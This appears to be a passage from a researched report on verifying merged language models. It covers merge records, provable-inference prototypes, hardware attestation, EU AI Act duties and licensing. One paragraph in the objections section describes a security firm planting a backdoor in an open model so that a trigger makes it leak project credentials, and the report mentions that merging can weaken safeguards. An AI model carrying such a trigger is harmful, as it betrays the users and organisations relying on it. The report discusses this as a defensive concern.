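The log also needs the software version, the type of processor and the number of requests the server processed together. Solberg explains in *Sable* (2026) that floating-point results depend on the GPU routine, the batch and the order of additions, and that a single different token affects every later one. Rerunning a request from an accurate log can therefore fail to reproduce the answer exactly.

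A test less sensitive to rounding is to feed the recorded answer back into the model and check how probable each recorded token was. Rounding differences can't build up, because every step starts from the recorded text. If the server always picked the most probable token, nearly all the recorded tokens should rank first or very close to it. This test could expose a very different base model, but it might not reveal that a weak adapter is missing, because such an adapter changes the probabilities very little.

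### Checks when an adapter loads

A log entry with a name such as "support-adapter" is of little use if someone has since replaced the file under that name. The server can avoid this by hashing each adapter as it loads and logging the hash. It can also catch a base mismatch at load time by comparing the base model in memory with the one the adapter declares.

According to Apple's 2025 documentation, an adapter for its on-device language model works with only one version of the model, so developers have to train a new adapter for each new version. This rule excludes some useful transfers, such as those Lin and colleagues made between Llama 3 and 3.1, but it also prevents accidental mismatches. Apple can enforce the rule because it controls both the model and the software that loads the adapter.

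An open server such as vLLM has to accept adapters from many sources, and its checks have had gaps. For example, vLLM silently ignored parts of Sandha and colleagues' Nemotron adapter. Checking only tensor names and shapes wouldn't catch a mismatch between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, so the operator should also compare hashes of the base models.

The operator can also count the matrices that received an update and compare the count with the number in the adapter file. Neither check would catch a server that loads an adapter correctly and drops it later. The server should therefore log which adapters are active during each request instead of copying the list from start-up.

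### FlashProve

Logs are enough for an operator looking for a fault, but a customer who suspects the operator has little reason to trust them. Signing the logs doesn't help much because, as Song points out, the signature comes from the operator. Customers of a closed service also can't repeat the calculation, since they don't have the weights.

*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), by researchers at the AI company Anthropic and several universities, presents FlashProve, which attaches a mathematical proof to an answer. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to specific weights without revealing them. For each request, it then produces a proof that the committed model gives that output for that input. Anyone with the fingerprint, the request and the answer can check the proof.

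Such proofs rely on random checks that take much less computation than repeating the work. For example, to check a claim that two large matrices A and B have the product C, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This avoids multiplying the two matrices, and if C is wrong, the results will almost certainly differ. Modern proof systems extend the idea to a whole calculation and can keep the numbers in it secret.

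The checks require equations to hold exactly, but floating-point results vary slightly from run to run. FlashProve therefore uses a version of the model that computes only with integers. The team tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its roughly 400 billion weights for each token.

According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), a proof for a request of 1,024 tokens takes up 18.78 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The fingerprint takes 39 minutes to make and lasts for about 16 million requests. Producing the proofs took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM needs to process the same text, and 94 times at the heaviest load. One H100, a high-end Nvidia GPU, handles about 110 tokens per second, so each request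 takes about nine seconds of GPU time. The GPU works on 24 requests at once, so a full batch takes nearly four minutes.

A provider that wants to prove its answers under the exact rule would have to serve the integer model, and this is a serious practical obstacle. Solberg reports that, on two sets of text, the integer model's most probable next token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. If the lower rate applied independently to each token, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout. Ticong, in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, reports that none of 192 replies from ordinary floating-point software matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

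By default, a proof covers only the single most probable token after the given text. An optional rule covers every token of a stored reply but also accepts tokens that were not the most probable. Ticong reports that checking the whole reply made no measurable difference to speed. Two merges that differ by one weak adapter will usually rank the same tokens near the top, so under the optional rule a reply from one could pass as a reply from the other.

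FlashProve accepts only mixture-of-experts models, so it could not cover the four-adapter Llama 3.1 8B merge. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) adds that FlashProve hides the weights but not the architecture, and that the time taken to produce a proof might leak information about the weights. The team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, but these guarantees don't automatically extend to the fast C++ code that users would run. The public repository describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact, and Anthropic has announced no plan to use it in its commercial services.

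### Two other proof systems

Solberg's Sable also uses an integer model but has different trade-offs. The figures below come from the developers' own tests, which used different models and hardware.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Random sampling | Not covered | Covered, with a fixed seed |
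| Weights stay secret | Yes | No, about 19,000 proofs would reveal them |
| Proof size | About 19 MB | 106 to 477 MiB |
| Extra computation | 70 to 95 times vLLM's prompt processing | 41 to 50 times Sable's own integer server |

Sable also works on dense models, which use every weight for every token. Most LoRA merges in the earlier sections use dense models. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 32B matched the 16-bit model's top choice at only 86.3% of positions. On school-level maths, the integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.7 points of the originals.

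Song's own design keeps the ordinary floating-point model and proves only a random sample of the computation, with an allowance for rounding. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. The check can still detect a substitute model that needs much less computation, because the substitution would affect nearly every step. It might miss an adapter whose effect stays within the rounding allowance.

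### Secure hardware

Some processors can produce evidence about the software they run, using much less computation than a mathematical proof requires. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, calls this remote attestation and says it is a feature of modern CPUs and some AI chips.

The chip holds a secret key from its manufacturer. When a customer sends a fresh random number, the hardware signs that number together with a hash of the running software. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the hash with the hash of the software the provider claims to run. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report.

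Attestation may show only that the server is running a genuine copy of vLLM, because the weights and adapters often load later as ordinary data. To cover them, the attested software has to hash every model file it loads and include the hashes in a signed report. It could also sign a log entry for each answer. This would suit LoGo, since the entry could list the 20 adapters and their multipliers, and the server could keep using floating-point arithmetic and random sampling. FlashProve's fingerprint covers one fixed set of weights, so a LoGo server would need a proof that also covers all 260 adapters and the choice among them.

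In return, the customer has to trust the hardware, which according to Song includes the manufacturer's keys, the chip's internal software, and its resistance to attacks that infer secrets from signs such as timing. The method also works only on certain chips, which according to Song don't include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Nvidia's stated protections for the H100 don't cover sophisticated physical attacks, which matters because the provider under suspicion may have the machine in its own building.

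### Connecting the fingerprint to the merge record

A proof of inference covers the integer model, while a merge record normally contains the hash of a 16-bit checkpoint. FlashProve's test used a third party's 4-bit version of Maverick, so the proofs do not establish whether that conversion was faithful to Meta's original. Solberg likewise notes that Sable's proofs do not involve the 16-bit checkpoint.

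Sable can close this gap for a merge with public weights. Its conversion program always gives the same output for the same checkpoint, and anyone can compute the fingerprint from that output. A verifier can check the checkpoint's hash against the merge record, convert the checkpoint, and compare its fingerprint with the one in the proof. FlashProve's fingerprint is designed to hide the weights, so outsiders can't recompute it from a checkpoint. Someone with access to the private files, such as an auditor, would have to confirm the match.

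The developer should also repeat the behavioural tests on the integer model, because conversion rounds the weights again, which can distort a small adapter's update.

None of these methods checks whether the merge was done correctly. If a developer merged the Llama 3 storytelling adapter into Llama 3.1 and committed to the result in a system that supports such models, its wrong answers to maths problems would still come with valid proofs. An adapter merged at an eighth of its intended strength would also pass. A valid proof would still help an investigator by ruling out a swapped model or a lost adapter on the server and pointing to the merge itself.

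## Who requires such records, and is the cost justified?

Most developers who merge models can choose whether to keep a merge record. The European Union's AI Act requires some of them to document how they built a model or product, although it doesn't mention merge records. Licences, industry guidance and customers add further demands.

### What the AI Act asks for

The Act's documentation rules for products cover high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Point 2(a) in the European Commission's *Annex 4* requires the provider of such a system to describe how it developed the system, including how it used, integrated or modified any pre-trained systems from third parties. A company that merges four public adapters into Llama 3.1 for a recruitment tool would therefore have to describe the merge. But the clause doesn't mention revisions, hashes or coefficients, so a description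 could satisfy it and still be too vague for anyone to rebuild the model.

General-purpose models have separate rules. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The minimum contents of the documentation, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the architecture, the number of weights and the licence. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep the documentation or inform other companies, unless the model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk, but they must still adopt the copyright policy and publish the summary.

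| Who | Duty most relevant to merges | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, and information for companies that build on the model | 2 August 2025, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 | Same | 2 August 2027 |
| Providers of stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in employment or education | Description of third-party models and how the provider modified them | 2 December 2027 |
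| Providers of high-risk AI inside products covered by EU safety law | Same | 2 August 2028 |

The last two dates are new. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general application date, which originally covered stand-alone systems. The original Act set 2 August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. The law firm Cobalt says the dates were delayed because the technical standards, the assessment system and the Commission's guidelines are still unfinished.

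Under the European Commission's (2025) guidelines on general-purpose models, when a provider merges its own checkpoints after the main pretraining run, the result counts as the same model, and the provider has to keep the documentation up to date. A company that merges its own experts, as Cohere did to build Command A, would have to update its documentation afterward but wouldn't have to treat each merge as a new model.

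### Does a merge make someone a provider?

The guidelines treat someone who merges adapters into another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the developer can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model, or a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk.

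A merge of LoRA adapters falls far below these thresholds. Multiplying out and adding the four updates in the merge by Aharon and colleagues takes at most about 1.5 trillion operations, and the lower threshold is roughly 20 billion times as high. A merge also involves no training, and the criterion counts training compute. Even if the adapters' own training were included, and each had trained on 100 million tokens, the total for all four would still be more than 1,000 times too low, at the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token.

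However, the compute figure is only a guide. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, calls it a rule of thumb and treats significant change as the real test. The Commission has been less consistent. Its FAQ describes the one-third figure as the condition for becoming a provider, and a spokesperson explained it the same way, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

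The difference matters for merges because they can change a model substantially without any training. The Commission expects a modification with that much compute to change a model significantly. This is a reason to regulate heavy retraining, but it doesn't show that modifications that use less compute are minor. In tests by Ma and colleagues, harmful requests succeeded far more often on one benchmark after a code model was added to the merge. A regulator would probably not call this a change in systemic risk, though, because the Act reserves that category for the most capable models. A merge that removed the safeguards from one of those models would be much harder to judge.

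Someone who merges public adapters into an open model almost certainly doesn't become a provider under the Commission's current guidelines. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question. The Commission says it may change its approach as the technology develops.

A developer who did become a provider would have to document only the modification, including any new training data. For a merge, this documentation would come close to a merge record. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission would presume that the merged model did too, and the developer would have the much heavier duties that apply to such models.

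### When the parts have different licences

A merge can also combine parts whose licences limit how people may use them. Meta's Llama licence restricts commercial use above a certain number of users, according to TechTarget's *A legal minefield*. The Apache 2.0 licence, common for software and models, has no such limit. Other licences allow only research use, or require anyone who passes on a modified version to use the same licence.

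If a developer merges an Apache 2.0 adapter and a research-only adapter into a Llama model, the cautious reading is that the merged file must meet all three sets of terms, because it contains material from all three sources. On that reading, the developer can't sell it, although the Apache and Llama licences allow commercial use. If another adapter's licence required the same terms for every derived model and forbade extra restrictions, no licence for the merged file could satisfy both that licence and Llama's. Merging an adapter with a small coefficient doesn't obviously avoid its terms, since a tenth of its update is still derived from the adapter.

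It is unclear how far such terms are binding. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation told TechTarget that a file of weights is basically data and contains no copyrightable work. If he is right, a licence based only on copyright may have little force, though some of its terms might still bind a person who accepted them as a contract. In May 2026 the Linux Foundation released OpenMDW 1.1, a licence that covers copyright, patents, database rights and trade secrets and requires little more than attribution. If every part of a merge used it, the terms wouldn't conflict.

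A single component with a restrictive licence can also affect a provider's duties under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model does not qualify for the open-source exemption if its licence limits use to research or adds conditions above a certain number of users. A provider who merged a component with such a licence into an otherwise open model and passed on its restrictions could lose the exemption.

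Nobody can read the licences from the merged weights, so a merge record should list the licence of each input alongside its hash. Cisco adds that reviewers can disagree about whether two models are related, which makes licences harder to enforce.

Some researchers are trying to let an adapter's maker prevent merging through the weights. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape*, train an adapter to work well at full strength and badly at any other. At each training step, they pick a random multiplier other than 1 and adjust the adapter to increase its errors at that multiplier while keeping them low at 1. Averaging four adapters multiplies each by 0.25, so a protected adapter should fail in the merge. Used alone on a CLIP image model, the protected adapters averaged 88.1% accuracy over eight tasks, the same as unprotected ones.

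This protection could create another hidden fault. A protected adapter would list the right base model, have an update of normal size and pass every test when used alone, but ruin the merge. A developer who didn't know about the protection would probably blame the merge method.

### Industry guidance and buyers

The security organisation OWASP covers adapters and model merging in the supply-chain entry of its list of risks for language-model applications. Microsoft and NVIDIA give more detailed advice in a joint paper on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Scovetta (2026) of Microsoft announced the paper on 16 October in *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments*.

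The paper recommends that companies "establish provenance before behavior", according to Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. A company should first use a signature to confirm that it has the file the publisher released, and only then test what the model does. If the model has no signature, the company should record its integrity as an open risk. One reason Microsoft and NVIDIA give for these checks is that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards while leaving its performance on tasks intact.

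Their order makes sense, because test results are of little use if they come from a different file. But a valid signature doesn't show that an adapter fits its base, so a company following the advice would also have to compare declared bases and ask for the merge settings.

On 1 December 2026, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for finding and reducing risks in how models behave, as Infosecurity Magazine reports in *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models*. The tools use the list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft drew up together.

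Some buyers want to know a model's lineage even when it works well. They may care because of the licence, a security policy or rules about foreign suppliers. The company that sells a model often did not train its base model. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, built its Composer 2 model partly on a Kimi model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and customers wanted to know this.

NVIDIA's Nemotron family shows how hard it would be to answer such questions without disclosure. According to NVIDIA's documentation, some of the models started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Llama and some from NVIDIA's own weights. In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested whether these origins were still detectable. They used Cisco's weight comparison and a method from the company VAIL that compares models' responses to fixed inputs. For each Nemotron model, they counted the Qwen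 models among its closest neighbours in a catalogue.

| Documented origin of the Nemotron model | Qwen share of neighbours, by weights | Qwen share of neighbours, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own weights | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Expected from Qwen's share of the catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

The averages follow the documented origins, but they would be weak evidence about a single model. Even the models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than the catalogue average would predict, possibly because NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data. Chang and colleagues treat the fingerprints as evidence and take the actual origins from NVIDIA's documentation. They suggest that buyers could require a bill of materials for each model and back it up with technical checks.

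### The argument for mandatory records

The case for requiring merge records rests on four premises:

1. Errors in assembling merged models are common.
2. Ordinary tests often miss them.
3. Nobody can reliably recover the parts afterwards.
4. Recording the parts during the merge costs very little.

The evidence for the first premise is suggestive. Aharon and colleagues sampled 200 adapters, and only 18 passed their checks. But the sample came from search results, so it doesn't represent the adapters that careful developers choose or the merges that companies release.

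The second premise is true of quick tests. Ten prompts didn't distinguish the storytelling adapter from adapters with the right base. Full benchmarks did show the damage, so a more accurate premise is that thorough tests can show that a merge is bad without showing why.

The third has the strongest support, because different combinations of adapters can add up to exactly the same weights. Even with a list of candidates, the test by Kawamoto and colleagues often failed to distinguish an adapter from an independently trained twin.

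The fourth is clearly true of computing time. Hashing a model the size of Llama 3.1 8B takes seconds, and the merging software already has the settings in memory. It is less certain for staff time, which none of the studies discussed here measures.

These premises give developers a good reason to keep records. To justify a legal duty, we must also show that developers won't keep them voluntarily and that other people bear the consequences. There is some evidence for both. When mrfakename asked a model maker for a MergeKit configuration, the maker no longer had it, and none of the 198 GGUF repositories that Liu and Tsai examined recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. In both cases, the gap mattered to people who hadn't made the model. The argument for a duty is weaker when a company merges adapters only for itself, because it bears most of the consequences of its own missing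 records.

### Objections

Nobody knows how often assembly errors reach released models, which weakens any claim about the total harm. A developer can still decide whether to keep records without knowing the exact rate. Suppose a record takes five minutes to make and saves two eight-hour days of searching whenever a merge fails in a way that the record would explain. Keeping records then saves time overall if more than about one merge in 190 fails that way. These figures are invented. A tool that wrote the record automatically would lower the break-even rate. The same calculation counts against requiring records for every merge, because a record of a throwaway merge that nobody would ever investigate saves no time.

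A record can help a developer repair a faulty merge, which answers another objection, that buyers need a model that works and so good final tests are enough. Tests would have exposed the fault in the merge that Aharon and colleagues planned before their audit. But a developer without a record might then have given up on merging, even though replacing two adapters would have recovered more than half of the loss.

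Tests are also much less likely to catch faults that appear only in special circumstances. Help Net Security describes how the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A trigger in the input made the model disclose project credentials. A merge record wouldn't reveal such a backdoor, because it would only list the altered file as an input. Once someone discovered the backdoor, though, companies could search their records for the file's hash and find every merge that used the file.

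Records can also be false, and a legal duty to keep them gives careless developers a reason to fill in fields with guesses. Guesses become less likely if the merging tool writes the record from the files it has loaded. Deliberate lies are harder to expose when an input is private and outsiders can't rebuild the merge, so the risk of false records is still a strong objection in those cases. It is a weak objection to using records to find honest mistakes, because developers have no reason to hide their own settings from themselves.

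The most serious objection to requiring everyone to keep these records is the burden on hobbyists and small firms. Cobalt warns that creating and passing on documentation under the AI Act takes ongoing resources. A large company can spread that cost over many products, and NVIDIA already includes model signing in its commercial AI platform. Someone who publishes a merge for free has no revenue to cover the cost and might stop publishing.

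EU law largely avoids this problem by putting the duty on the company that sells a high-risk system. A hobbyist can publish an undocumented merge, but a company that wants to use it in such a system must find out what is in it or choose another model. This protects hobbyists, but small companies can find themselves unable to write the required description, because the person who made the merge may have lost the settings. Automatic records in popular merging tools would help both groups more than a new form, and tool makers could add them without waiting for a law.

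### Four levels of checking

The available measures differ in cost and in the faults they address. In the table, each row lists only what that measure adds.

| Measure | Main cost | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-name check | Reading one short file per adapter | Adapters that declare another base | Empty adapters, wrong multipliers, false labels |
| Full merge record | Seconds to minutes of hashing per merge | Wrong versions, coefficients and scaling rules, if someone reads the record | Lies, unless someone rebuilds the merge |
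| Signed attestations | Managing keys or signing accounts, and checking signatures | Files or records that someone changed after signing | False statements by the signer |
| Run-time proof | About 40 to 95 times the ordinary computation in current prototypes | A server that runs a different model | Every error made before the provider committed to the weights |

The easiest check looks for the most common fault in the survey by Aharon and colleagues, an adapter that declares a different base model from the one used in the merge. A developer can run it before merging, when replacing an adapter takes almost no effort.

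A full record takes slightly more effort to keep, but it helps with a wider range of faults, especially those noticed months later, as long as it includes details such as the multipliers and the output hash.

Signing adds little computation because the developer has already calculated the hashes. The extra work is protecting keys, deciding whose signatures to accept, and responding when someone steals a key or a login token. CoSAI's second level, which links a merged model to its parents, also depends on the suppliers of the base model and adapters signing their own files, and a developer can't make up for missing signatures by spending more.

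Run-time proof is the only one of the four that needs more computation the more the model is used. FlashProve takes nine seconds of GPU time to prove each answer, so a million answers would take 2,500 GPU-hours. The developer, by contrast, hashes the merged file only once.
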